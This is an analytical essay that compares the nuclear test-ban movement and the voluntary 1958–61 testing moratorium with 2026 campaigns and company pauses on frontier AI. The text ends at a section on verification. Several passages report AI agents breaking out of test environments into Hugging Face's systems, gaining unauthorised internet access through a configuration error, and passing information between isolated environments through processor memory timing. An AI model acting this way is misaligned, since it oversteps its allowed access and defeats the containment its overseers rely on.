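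A few weeks later, after a speech in St. Louis, the chemist Linus Pauling drafted his petition with the biologist Barry Commoner and the physicist Edward Condon. It stated that each added amount of radiation damages human health everywhere and called for an international agreement to stop testing. About 2,000 American scientists signed within weeks. In January 1958 Pauling gave the United Nations a version with more than 9,000 signatures from many countries. The petition made it hard for the Commission to claim that only uninformed people were worried, although it did not settle the science.

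SANE grew out of meetings in 1957 led by Norman Cousins, the magazine editor who had urged Schweitzer to speak, and the Quaker Clarence Pickett. Its founders meant it to be a small committee. After it published a full-page advertisement in the New York Times that November, people around the country started local chapters on their own. By the following summer, SANE had about 130 chapters and some 25,000 members. In Britain, about 5,000 people came to CND's first public meeting in February 1958. At Easter that year, thousands joined a march from London to the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston.

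Women Strike for Peace began in response to the Soviet Union resuming nuclear testing in September 1961. Dagmar Wilson, an illustrator of children's books, and a few friends in Washington called on women to leave their homes and jobs for a day. By the organisers' count, about 50,000 did so in 60 cities on 1 November. Their slogans included "Pure Milk, Not Poison".

### From the air to children's bones

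The milk in that slogan contained strontium-90, a radioactive form of the metal strontium. Strontium is chemically similar to calcium, so plants and animals take up both. This is how it reached children:

1. When a bomb splits uranium or plutonium atoms, some of the fragments soon turn into strontium-90.
2. A very large explosion carries these particles into the stratosphere, above the weather, where winds spread them around the world.
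3. The particles sink into the lower air, and rain washes them onto grass and soil.
4. Cows eat the grass. Their bodies filter out much of the strontium, but some passes into the milk along with the calcium.
5. Children drink the milk and use its calcium to build bones and teeth, together with some of the strontium.
6. The strontium stays in the bone for years and irradiates the bone and the marrow, where blood cells form. Half of it decays in about 29 years.

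Children took up more strontium-90 than adults, relative to the calcium in their bodies, because they were building new bone and drank a lot of milk. Its radiation could in principle cause bone cancer or leukaemia.

The Atomic Energy Commission was already measuring strontium-90 in human bones through Project Sunshine. But the bones came from the dead, which limited the supply and made the work unpleasant to publicise. In 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed collecting baby teeth instead, since children lose them naturally.

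At the end of that year, a citizens' group in St. Louis, the Committee for Nuclear Information, started the Baby Tooth Survey with the city's university dental schools, under the direction of the physician Louise Reiss. Parents posted each tooth with a card that gave the child's date of birth, where the mother had lived during pregnancy, and whether the child had drunk breast milk or formula. Each donor received a badge that read "I gave my tooth to science". Most of a baby tooth's crown forms before birth and during the first year, and the strontium in it remains there, so the tooth shows how much strontium reached the child during those months. A single tooth contained too little to measure well, so the researchers pooled teeth from children of similar age and history.

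The survey collected about 300,000 teeth by 1970. Its first results, which Reiss published in *Science* in November 1961, showed a rise in strontium-90 among children born in the early 1950s. The best-known result is that children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much as children born in 1950. Nobody could have known this when the three governments signed the treaty in August 1963, because the children born that year had not yet shed their baby teeth. Before 1963 the survey probably influenced opinion mainly by involving tens of thousands of families in the research. Milk measurements by government and consumer groups were quicker and gave people a current figure.

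The survey measured exposure and did not count illnesses. Whether so little strontium made anyone ill was the question on which the scientists disagreed.

### The dispute over low doses

Scientists knew that large doses of radiation cause leukaemia. In May 1957 the geneticist Edward Lewis, also writing in *Science*, compared atomic bomb survivors, patients who had received X-ray treatment, and radiologists. He found that the number of cases rose roughly in proportion to the dose. His estimate was about two extra cases a year per million people for each rem, the unit of dose then in use. (For the radiation involved here, 100 rem corresponds to about one gray.)

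Suppose that fallout gives every person on Earth 0.1 rem, about as much as people received in a year from rocks, cosmic rays and other natural sources. Suppose also that Lewis's proportion holds at this low dose and that the added risk lasts for 20 years. With a world population of about 2.8 billion in 1957, the sum is:

- Added risk for one person in one year: 0.1 × 2 ÷ 1,000,000, or 2 in 10 million.
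- Added risk for one person over 20 years: 4 in a million, or 1 in 250,000.
- Expected cases in the world over 20 years: 2.8 billion × 4 ÷ 1,000,000, or 11,200.

Leukaemia was almost always fatal then, so this means roughly 11,200 deaths. Pauling had said publicly that spring that tests would kill about 10,000 people through leukaemia. A government would need a very good reason to carry out tests that it expected to kill 11,200 people, even though an individual could reasonably ignore a risk of 1 in 250,000.

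The Atomic Energy Commission and its allies disputed that the effects of low doses could be inferred from those of high ones. The people in Lewis's data had mostly received hundreds or thousands of times more than 0.1 rem. If the body repairs small amounts of damage, there may be a threshold below which radiation causes no leukaemia, and the expected number of deaths would be zero. Counting deaths could not settle the question. If leukaemia killed about 50 people per million each year, it was already killing 140,000 worldwide, and another 560 deaths would have been too few to distinguish from ordinary variation. The Commission also argued that people living at high altitude receive more natural radiation without evident harm, and that the tests were necessary for national defence.

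The Commission's position was weaker on genetic damage. In 1956 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences concluded that any dose of radiation, however small, could cause mutations that a person's descendants might inherit. The Commission largely accepted this and argued only that the number of mutations would be small.

Radiation authorities still assume, when they set safety limits, that risk is proportional to dose down to zero. Pauling's method has therefore held up better than the Commission's objections, though the effects of worldwide fallout remain too small to observe directly. The Commission also had a conflict of interest, because it was judging the safety of its own tests.

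### What the polls asked

Americans learned about fallout slowly. In 1955, only about one in six people polled by Gallup could correctly say what the word meant. By 1957, about half thought it was a real danger. Support for a test ban also depended on whether the poll question mentioned the Soviet Union, so it did not simply rise with awareness of fallout. The figures in the table are rounded Gallup results.

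| Date | What Gallup asked Americans | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 1954 | Should the United States stop hydrogen bomb tests? | 20% yes, 71% no |
| Spring 1957 | Should it stop if all other nations, including the Soviet Union, do so? | 63% yes, 27% no |
| April 1958 | Should it stop? | 29% yes, 60% no |
| Late 1959 | Should the moratorium continue for another year? | 77% yes |
| Summer 1961 | Should the United States resume testing? | 55% yes, 26% no |
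| September 1963 | Should the Senate approve the Partial Test Ban Treaty? | 63% yes, 17% no |

Support for a halt was more than twice as high in 1957, when people were asked about both sides stopping, as in 1958, when they were asked about an unconditional halt. Support for an unconditional halt grew by only nine points between 1954 and 1958, despite campaigning by Schweitzer, Pauling and SANE. The campaigners had persuaded many people that fallout was dangerous, but most Americans still did not want the United States to stop testing alone.

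Recent AI polls seldom allow this comparison. In a Quinnipiac poll of 29 September 2026, 79% of American voters thought safety more important than innovation in AI, according to Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*, but the question didn't mention China or ask about stopping anything. The Future of Life Institute's polling did ask about a ban, and 64% agreed with the Statement on Superintelligence, but that figure doesn't show how many would still agree if China carried on. If opinion about AI follows the same pattern as opinion about nuclear testing in 1957 and 1958, support for a halt by the United States alone would be much lower.

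### Which AI harms resemble fallout?

Fallout made a better political issue than the danger of nuclear war because the harm was already happening, scientists could measure it, nobody had consented to it, and much of it fell on children. AI causes or threatens several kinds of harm, but none clearly has all four of these features.

The AI event most like Castle Bravo happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In both cases, developers misjudged a test and harmed outsiders. OpenAI later described the incident as a warning about increasingly capable agents, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. The incident alarmed some people enough to act. A Guardian report that Formosa Deportiva reprinted in October describes a 28-year-old London bartender who had never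 taken direct action before. She joined Pull the Plug after the incident and after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic warning that superintelligence could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

But the agents made nobody ill, and the victims were technology companies. The attack had no noticeable effect on most people's lives, whereas Japanese families in 1954 had to decide whether fish was safe to eat.

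Job losses are a more immediate concern. Financial Express (2026) cites a tracker that counted more than 120,000 layoffs at 228 technology companies by July 2026, but the tracker counts all layoffs, and companies also cut jobs because of interest rates, falling sales or earlier overhiring. Strontium-90 was much easier to trace to its cause. Almost none exists in nature, so researchers who found it in a tooth knew it had come from a bomb. Nobody can tell from a redundancy notice with the same confidence whether AI was the cause. Even if it was, the model responsible may already be on sale, and a pause on new training runs would leave it in use.

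Human extinction, the harm that many supporters of a pause fear most, is not happening now and cannot be measured in advance. The argument for taking it seriously resembles Pauling's, since a small probability multiplied by billions of people gives a large expected number of deaths. But Lewis could extrapolate to small doses of radiation from people who had developed leukaemia after large ones. People who warn of extinction have to extrapolate from incidents in which AI agents misbehaved and did limited damage to a catastrophe with no precedent. If Lewis's proportion held, fallout was also almost certain to kill some thousands of people, though nobody could say which ones, whereas extinction would either kill everyone or not happen at all. A sceptic about AI therefore has more room for doubt than the Atomic Energy Commission had.

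Consent is a stronger point for the AI campaigners. Pull the Plug members who interrupted a technology industry dinner in London shouted "We did not consent" to the planned expansion. Nobody outside the companies voted on whether to build systems that might replace workers or escape control. But many people choose to use AI products every day, whereas the strontium-90 in 1950s fallout was purely a by-product that people could reject without giving anything up.

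Concern for children is also part of the AI debate, but it is mostly about products rather than training runs. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. During the London march of February 2026, Transformer reports, a speaker outside Meta's offices asked the crowd whether they trusted technology companies to protect their children, and the crowd shouted no. PauseAI's British director told the Guardian that people he met while leafleting in Brixton worried about cognitive decline in schools. These fears are serious, and parents can understand them without knowing anything about machine learning. However, the obvious remedies are age limits, safer design and rules for schools. Parents who wanted strontium-90 out of milk had no comparable remedy, because only ending open-air tests would stop the supply.

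Data centres may come closest to fallout as a focus for protest. People living near them can measure their noise, water use and effect on electricity bills. Maxime Fournes, who heads PauseAI Global, calls them a "very physical, concrete object of protest". In Scotland, where companies plan at least 21 data centres, a rural conservation charity's supporter list grew from 400 to 4,000. In the Quinnipiac poll, 85% of Democrats, 76% of independents and 55% of Republicans opposed new data centres in their own communities. But these harms are only loosely linked to frontier AI. A company could satisfy many objectors by paying for its own power and building far from towns, while continuing to train more capable models.

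### Crowds and sign-ups

Protests specifically about AI safety have grown from very small numbers. In London, a few dozen people attended a PauseAI protest in the summer of 2025, and about 300 joined the march of February 2026. In San Francisco, nearly 200 people marched in March and about 400 on 11 July, according to Financial Express. Yeni Şafak reports that "hundreds" joined a London march by PauseAI's British branch some time after the attack on Hugging Face. Growth has been uneven. Lupa.cz's *Musíme omezit nové algoritmy, výrobu čipů a regulovat výpočetní výkon* reports that organisers in Prague hoped for 500 people on 31 August and got a few dozen at most, compared with eight at an earlier protest there.

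The July march in San Francisco took place on the same days as the attack on Hugging Face, before the public knew about it, so the attack can't explain the turnout. PauseAI's sign-ups better indicate the effect of the summer's news. After the Hugging Face incident, about 100 new volunteers signed up each week, double the earlier rate, according to the Guardian. In the week of Coxon's warning in September, 681 signed up. These figures come from PauseAI itself, and signing up is a much smaller commitment than working regularly for a campaign.

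Still, a person's warning seems to have attracted far more supporters than the incident did. The American test-ban campaign developed in a similar way. Most Americans still favoured testing after Castle Bravo, and the movement grew after Schweitzer, Pauling and other respected people explained what fallout might do. AI campaigners may therefore gain more from scientists and employees who speak out than from another technical failure, unless that failure hurts people directly.

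The movement to halt AI development is still small, even for a new movement. Pull the Plug has about 300 members, while thousands filled a hall for CND's first meeting.

### Is the danger too abstract?

According to a September 2026 article in Foreign Affairs, which Minval republished in Russian, AI incidents are unlikely to produce lasting political pressure. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all reported that advanced models left their test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The reports caused alarm in Washington, but the incidents are remote from most people's daily lives and have not caused large-scale harm, so the danger still seems abstract. On this view, AI has had no decisive event like the use of nuclear weapons in 1945, which turned fear into political action. Digi24's Romanian summary, *Norocul se poate epuiza*, explicitly names Hiroshima and Nagasaki.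 The article adds that governments should not wait for such an event.

This seems right as a description of public opinion in 2026. The claim that a movement needs a decisive event is weaker. Klyman and Piliero made a similar claim, and the eighteen years between Hiroshima and the 1963 treaty count against both. The Gallup poll of April 1954 shows that Castle Bravo did not settle the matter for Americans either. For most of them, the danger from fallout was abstract too. They could not see or taste strontium-90, and no doctor could name a patient it had killed. The danger became concrete over several years, as scientists measured strontium-90 in milk and teeth and explained the results to parents.

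PauseAI leaders da Rui and Fournes make a related argument in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They accept that a pause will almost certainly require a triggering event, but argue that only a movement that already exists can make use of it. They describe a member of the European Parliament who agreed with them but asked for more public support before she could act. The essay is an appeal for donations, so they have a reason to stress the need to organise in advance. Japan in 1954 is a partial counterexample, because no national campaign against the bomb existed when the Lucky Dragon came home. But local women's groups and other civic associations did exist, and they could start collecting signatures within weeks.

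The best reply to Foreign Affairs is therefore that campaigners can make an abstract danger concrete without a catastrophe if they have something to measure. AI campaigners don't yet have a suitable measure. Researchers can test what models can do and count incidents, but a parent can't learn from either figure what the latest training run has done to their child. Autonomous weapons might make the danger more concrete. Research by Social Change Lab, which Transformer saw before publication, found that they were the issue most likely to make the public regard AI as a threat. But a campaign built on that fear might lead to limits on weapons without restricting how frontier models are trained.

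## Why did the voluntary halt of 1958–1961 fail, and what does that say about voluntary AI pauses?

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years from November 1958, although no treaty required them to. The Soviet Union ended the halt on 1 September 1961 by exploding a bomb in the atmosphere, two days after announcing that it would resume testing. AI companies that promise to slow down without a law or treaty are in a similar position, so the moratorium is evidence about how long such promises last.

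### From the first declarations to the halt

The Soviet Union declared a halt on 31 March 1958, just after finishing a large series of tests. It reserved the right to resume if the United States and Britain kept testing. Both went ahead with the tests they had planned for that year, so the declaration produced no joint halt.

American policy changed in August, after experts from both sides meeting in Geneva agreed that a control system could detect tests. In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, Eisenhower (1958) offered to stop testing for a year from the start of treaty negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed. He would renew the halt a year at a time only if an inspection system was working and talks on wider arms control were making progress.

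The United States and Britain stopped testing on 31 October, when negotiations opened, although the current American series was unfinished. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November. Eisenhower (1958) declared in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* that these tests had released the United States from its offer. He could have ended the moratorium in its first week, but he kept it "for the time being" and said he hoped the Soviet Union would join, which it then did.

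### Free to resume

In August 1959 the United States extended its testing halt to the end of the year, and the Soviet government said it would not test unless the Western powers did. According to TIME, the American public had hardly debated the halt until then. Around the halt's first anniversary, Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, argued on television that the country must not fall behind and should resume testing, perhaps underground.

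Officials also disagreed about the halt. *Memorandum of Meeting*, a State Department record, shows Secretary of State Christian Herter proposing to continue it week by week while publicly reserving the right to end it. Vice President Richard Nixon had met people who wanted to start underground tests at once and others who wanted the United States never to test again.

The president's decision was close to Herter's position. Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, announced on 29 December that the halt would expire two days later and that the United States would then consider itself "free to resume nuclear weapons testing". From January 1960, its only commitment was to give notice before resuming. Weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue in the meantime. In *Memorandum From McCone to the AEC General Manager*, John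 McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, recorded the same decision for his staff and added that the United States still wanted an agreement.

France, which had never joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960 and tested three more over the next 14 months. A few months before the first test, the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Scores Truman on Testing* (1959) had argued that only a universal ban on all tests could keep many more countries from starting weapons programmes. Because France was an ally of the United States and Britain, the Soviet government could also complain that the Western side was still testing.

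In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a summit in Paris collapsed. The test ban talks continued with little result. When they reopened in March 1961 under President Kennedy, the American delegation reported that the Soviet negotiators were "not budging in even the most minute particular", according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks.

### The Soviet Union resumes

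The American government was also considering new tests by then. On 7 August 1961 Kennedy approved larger laboratory experiments, of up to one ton, and the next day his national security adviser asked the Atomic Energy Commission for a standby plan to resume testing. Both documents appear in the US State Department's *August 1961*, a list of papers from that month.

The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing. A week later, American intelligence analysts set out the likely motives in *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961). Soviet military leaders wanted to test new designs, most urgently for defence against missiles. Khrushchev was also trying to force the West to give way over Berlin, after a show of troops and aircraft that summer had failed to do so. The analysts thought he had probably decided in late July, but preparations at the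 test sites had been under way for many months in case he chose to resume.

They also believed that the Soviet leaders had spent the spring waiting for the United States to resume testing first and take the blame. When the United States didn't, Moscow announced its own return to testing two days before a conference of non-aligned states opened in Belgrade. The conference would probably have condemned any return to testing, and the Soviet government preferred to act before it could.

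The White House (1961) called the announcement "a form of atomic blackmail". On 3 September Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed that all three countries end tests in the atmosphere, without inspectors. France dissociated itself from the proposal, according to the US State Department's *September 1961*. After more Soviet explosions, Kennedy ordered tests that would produce no fallout (*Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*, 1961), but left the offer open until 9 September. Khrushchev turned it down. The United States resumed testing on 15 September with a small underground test in Nevada. By then it had announced ten Soviet tests.

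The Soviet Union carried out more than 40 nuclear tests in about two months, including one of roughly 50 megatons. The United States did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. That spring, Kennedy admitted that American tests would probably provoke more Soviet ones. But he had decided that not testing while others did was "the greater risk", according to *Kennedy Prefers Treaty To Tests*, a newspaper report of his press conference.

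Burr and Montford (2003), who edited a collection of documents on the test ban, attribute the end of the moratorium to pressure for testing on both sides. The papers from August 1961 support this explanation, but the Soviet Union gave in to the pressure first and was much better prepared to test.

### Why the halt could end so easily

No treaty defined the three governments' obligations to each other. Each had made its own declaration with its own conditions, so they could disagree about whether anyone had broken a promise. Kennedy accused the Soviet Union of breaking the moratorium. The Soviet government had promised not to test unless the Western powers did, but it could point to the French tests, and the United States had announced 20 months earlier that it was free to resume testing.

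The two sides also hadn't agreed on a penalty for resuming tests. The main deterrent was the anger of other countries. The American *National Intelligence Estimate* predicted that this anger would be considerable if the United States resumed first, and that most peoples would expect the Soviet Union to follow and would fear another step towards war. The prospect of such a reaction probably helped to restrain both sides for a time, but it worked only while governments cared more about foreign opinion than about new weapons or Berlin.

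The halt also covered only explosions, so a government could dig tunnels, build instruments and design bombs without breaking its word. According to Ogle's history of the American return to testing, the United States had dismantled most of its test facilities in Nevada and the Pacific, and rebuilding them was slow and expensive. Weapons scientists who think a halt is temporary can build up a stock of ideas to test later, but if they think it is permanent, laboratories find it hard to keep their weapons groups together. A government that secretly plans to resume therefore has an advantage over one that hopes the halt will last.

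### What three years without tests achieved

The three powers exploded more than 100 bombs in 1958 before they stopped. They then went 34 months without a test, apart from laboratory experiments with tiny nuclear yields. The only new fallout came from the French tests in the Sahara. Diplomats kept meeting in Geneva through the U-2 affair and a change of American president, and agreed on the wording of many treaty articles.

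The halt only delayed some tests. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out more tests than in any other year, partly because their scientists had designs waiting. The experience also made Kennedy wary of informal halts. When he postponed some underground tests during negotiations in January 1963, he said that he had "no intention of again accepting an indefinite moratorium" and that he would keep the country ready to resume at any time (Kennedy, 1963, *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*).

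Even so, the moratorium lasted 34 months, more than five times as long as the six-month AI pause proposed in the open letter of March 2023. Its failure is a reason to doubt that a voluntary halt can last for decades, but only weak evidence against a halt of six months.

### A worked example with two rivals

Suppose two rivals, A and B, must each decide whether to stop testing. The numbers are invented, and a higher number means a better result. If both stop, each gets 4, because both avoid the cost and the fallout and neither falls behind. If both continue, each gets 2. A side that stops while its rival continues gets 0. The result of continuing alone depends on how far ahead a side can get before its rival catches up. The table gives A's results.

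| A's choice | If B stops | If B continues |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 4 | 0 |
| Continue, when A can gain only a small lead | 3 | 2 |
| Continue, when A can gain a large lead | 5 | 2 |

When A can gain only a small lead, it does best by copying B. It should stop if it is confident enough that B will stop, and the table shows how confident it has to be. Let *p* be the probability that B stops:

- Stopping gives A an average of 4*p*.
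- Continuing gives A an average of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which equals 2 + *p*.
- Stopping is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, so when *p* is greater than 2/3.

A government that prefers a joint halt will therefore keep testing if it thinks there is only an even chance that its rival will stop.

When A can gain a large lead, it should continue regardless of what B does, because it gets 5 rather than 4 if B stops and 2 rather than 0 if B continues. If B is in the same position, both continue and each gets 2, although each would have gotten 4 if both had stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

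Secret preparation can turn a small lead into a large one. If both sides are equally ready, B can answer A's first test within weeks, and A gains little by going first. But suppose A has spent months preparing its test sites while B has taken its own apart. Breaking the halt now gives A 5 instead of 3, so A breaks it. B doesn't need proof of this to act. If B sees more than a one-in-three chance that A is preparing, its confidence in A falls below two-thirds and B will resume as well, even if both sides wanted to keep the halt.

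A penalty of more than 1 for resuming first would bring that side's result below 4, making stopping the better choice again. Foreign anger was evidently too small a penalty in 1961. B can also protect the halt by staying ready to test, which was Kennedy's policy in January 1963. This readiness reduces the lead A could gain by resuming.

### Pauses for repairs

OpenAI stopped some of its work several times in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever the models could execute code or reach the internet. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August the company also paused any work on its upcoming model Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, because it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness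 Framework* requires safeguards during the development of a model that dangerous, even if there are no plans to release it.

Later in August the company disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and a scoring system rewards success. Another pause followed in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The table shows what happened to each pause.

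| What OpenAI stopped in 2026 | What happened next |
|---|---|
| Riskier uses of frontier models in research clusters, from July | OpenAI restored them case by case under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | It resumed after two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | It was still holding the run back on 18 August, while it did smaller-scale training and evaluations |
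| Training and internal use of its most capable models, from 20 September | It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days |

These pauses took up company resources. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the extra monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company moved resources to safety. During the September pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*, passed information between isolated environments through the timing of a processor's memory. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access.

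Anthropic, too, reported at the end of August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

A company that pauses for repairs isn't trying to make its rivals stop, and it doesn't need them to. In the worked example, suppose that continuing with weak safeguards does the company 3 in expected damage. Continuing alone with a large lead is then worth 2 instead of 5, and continuing alongside a rival is worth −1 instead of 2. The company does better by stopping, whatever its rival does. Once it has fixed the safeguards, it no longer has that reason to stop. The nuclear equivalent would be a government that closes its test site after an accident and reopens it when the equipment works. That is welcome, but it doesn't show whether rivals can agree to a halt.

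OpenAI also decided for itself when the repairs were good enough. It told outside evaluators that it had fixed the flaws they found in its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### From pledges to pacing

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its technology outpaced its safeguards, regardless of what other companies did. It removed that promise in February 2026.

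In June, Anthropic said that a pause it could support would need several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to "agree to stop under the same conditions" (Fortune, 2026). A company that paused alone would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, which matches the result of 0 in the worked example. Anthropic added that somebody would have to decide what starts and ends a pause and who oversees it, questions the governments of 1958 had left open. OpenAI wrote that same week that no single company should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

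Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that Anthropic was sincere. He told Scientific American that he thought Anthropic's chief executive wanted "to keep going full speed ahead" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

Three months later that chief executive asked for less speed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a more capable swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, but stressed that pacing "does not mean halting model training". His plan has three steps:

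1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law makes such coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

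Of the three steps, only the first doesn't depend on rivals. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman said that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk agreed with Amodei but thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If Musk is right, the companies would be like nuclear powers that kept testing new bombs and only delayed deploying them, and each would still have reason to fear what the others were building.

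Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* raises a further doubt about voluntary pauses, which is that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, even if scientific rivals may. Geneticists did so in the 1970s, when they met at Asilomar in California to agree on limits for work with DNA. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, are competing for customers before stock market listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

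On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a safety role for company boards. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it shares the moratorium's main weakness. It also commits its signatories to less than the moratorium did, since companies can improve auditing without stopping training.

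Amodei moved towards legislation in November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with compulsory risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and speed limits on AI that improves itself. A law could supply the penalty that the moratorium lacked, at least for companies in one country. But he also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first and because he thinks it can be made safe. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

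### Would a conditional pause work better?

Stop the AI Race, the campaign led by Michaël Trazzi, wants the heads of AI companies to commit to a conditional pause, in which each company would stop if all the other leading developers stopped too. Its supporters also want governments to act. At a march of a few dozen people in San Francisco on 17 September, organisers called for a global treaty and urged employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to leave their jobs, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026).

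A conditional promise to halt answers the objection that stopping alone would hurt a company too much. The company never has to accept the result of 0 that comes from doing so, because it chooses between a joint halt, worth 4, and a joint race, worth 2. Eisenhower's offer of August 1958 worked in much the same way and helped produce a halt by three governments within three months.

A conditional promise removes the fear of stopping alone, but not the temptation to cheat when a large lead is available. During the moratorium, Eisenhower openly continued weapons research, and the Soviet Union prepared its test sites. Under a promise that covers only training runs, a company could likewise keep buying chips, collecting data and designing its next model, then begin a huge training run on the day the pause ends.

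The three nuclear powers tolerated the French tests for 18 months because France was far behind them. An AI pause that depended on all leading developers joining would give each of them a veto, including any that thinks the danger is exaggerated. Campaigners could instead ask for a promise that takes effect once most leading companies have joined, but Amodei's insistence on staying ahead of China suggests he would still want Chinese laboratories among them.

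Campaigners have one possible penalty that nobody could use against the Soviet Union. In September they proposed that researchers refuse to work for a company that breaks a joint pause. AI companies compete for a small number of researchers, who can leave, so if enough of them refused, the company would suffer more than Khrushchev did from foreign anger. Amodei writes that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become much more interested in it. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" are evidently worried, but signing a letter is much easier than giving up a job.

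Rivals would also need to know when a pause had ended. Eisenhower promised advance notice before resuming tests, and even Khrushchev gave two days' notice. OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October but didn't announce it until 23 October. It had paused for repairs, so nobody had asked it to give notice. In a joint pause, three weeks of undisclosed training would give a developer a head start over its rivals.

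## How did verification decide what could be banned, and could an AI halt be checked?

Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others keep it. Negotiators set out in 1958 to ban all nuclear tests, but the ban they agreed on in 1963 covered only tests that each side thought it could detect from outside the other's territory. An AI halt would be harder to check this way because very little of a training run is visible from outside the building.

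### How outsiders detect a nuclear test

An explosion in the atmosphere is hard to hide because it produces a flash, a pressure wave that instruments can detect thousands of kilometres away, and radioactive debris that drifts across borders. The United States learned of the first Soviet bomb in September 1949, when an American weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska collected debris from it.

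Sound travels even better under water, so underwater microphones can pick up an explosion on the far side of an ocean. Tests in outer space leave no debris for a plane to collect, and detecting them takes satellites that register X-rays and other radiation. The United States launched its first pair in October 1963, two months after signing the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

When a bomb explodes deep underground, the rock usually traps the flash and nearly all the debris. Distant observers must then rely on seismographs, which also record thousands of earthquakes a year. The best method in the 1950s for telling explosions from earthquakes used the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so every station should first register a push. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so some stations first register a push and others a pull.

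This works well for large events. In a small one, the first movement may be weaker than the background trembling from wind, waves and traffic. If no station clearly records a pull, nobody can rule out a bomb. Inspectors then have to go to the site and drill for radioactive material.

### Rainier and the Geneva experts

The United States carried out its first fully contained underground nuclear test, Rainier, on 19 September 1957. Engineers exploded a 1.7-kiloton bomb (equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT) in a tunnel about 270 metres beneath a mesa in Nevada, and no fallout escaped. The test gave the Atomic Energy Commission a way to continue testing without contaminating milk with fallout. It also gave seismologists their first good recording of a small underground blast.

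In March 1958 the Commission announced that no station more than 250 miles away had detected Rainier. The journalist I. F. Stone checked with government seismologists and learned that a station in Alaska, more than 2,000 miles away, had recorded it. The Commission corrected its statement, but the error had favoured those who said a ban could not be checked, so supporters of a ban had reason to distrust later official estimates.

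Scientists from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva as the Conference of Experts from 1 July to 21 August 1958. They proposed a worldwide network of 160 to 170 control posts on land, each with about 30 staff, and about ten ships. They expected the network to detect and identify underground explosions down to about 5 kilotons, and to identify about 90% of equally strong earthquakes as natural. That would leave between 20 and 100 unexplained events a year, and inspectors could visit those sites.

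The agreement rested on very little data, since Rainier was the only contained nuclear explosion the experts could study. In October 1958, just before the moratorium began, the United States set off several more bombs underground in Nevada. Their signals were weaker than the experts had predicted. In January 1959 the American delegation told the Soviets that the network could reliably identify only explosions above about 20 kilotons, four times the earlier limit. The Soviet delegation suspected that the Americans were looking for a way out and refused for months to discuss the new figures.

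### Muffling a blast

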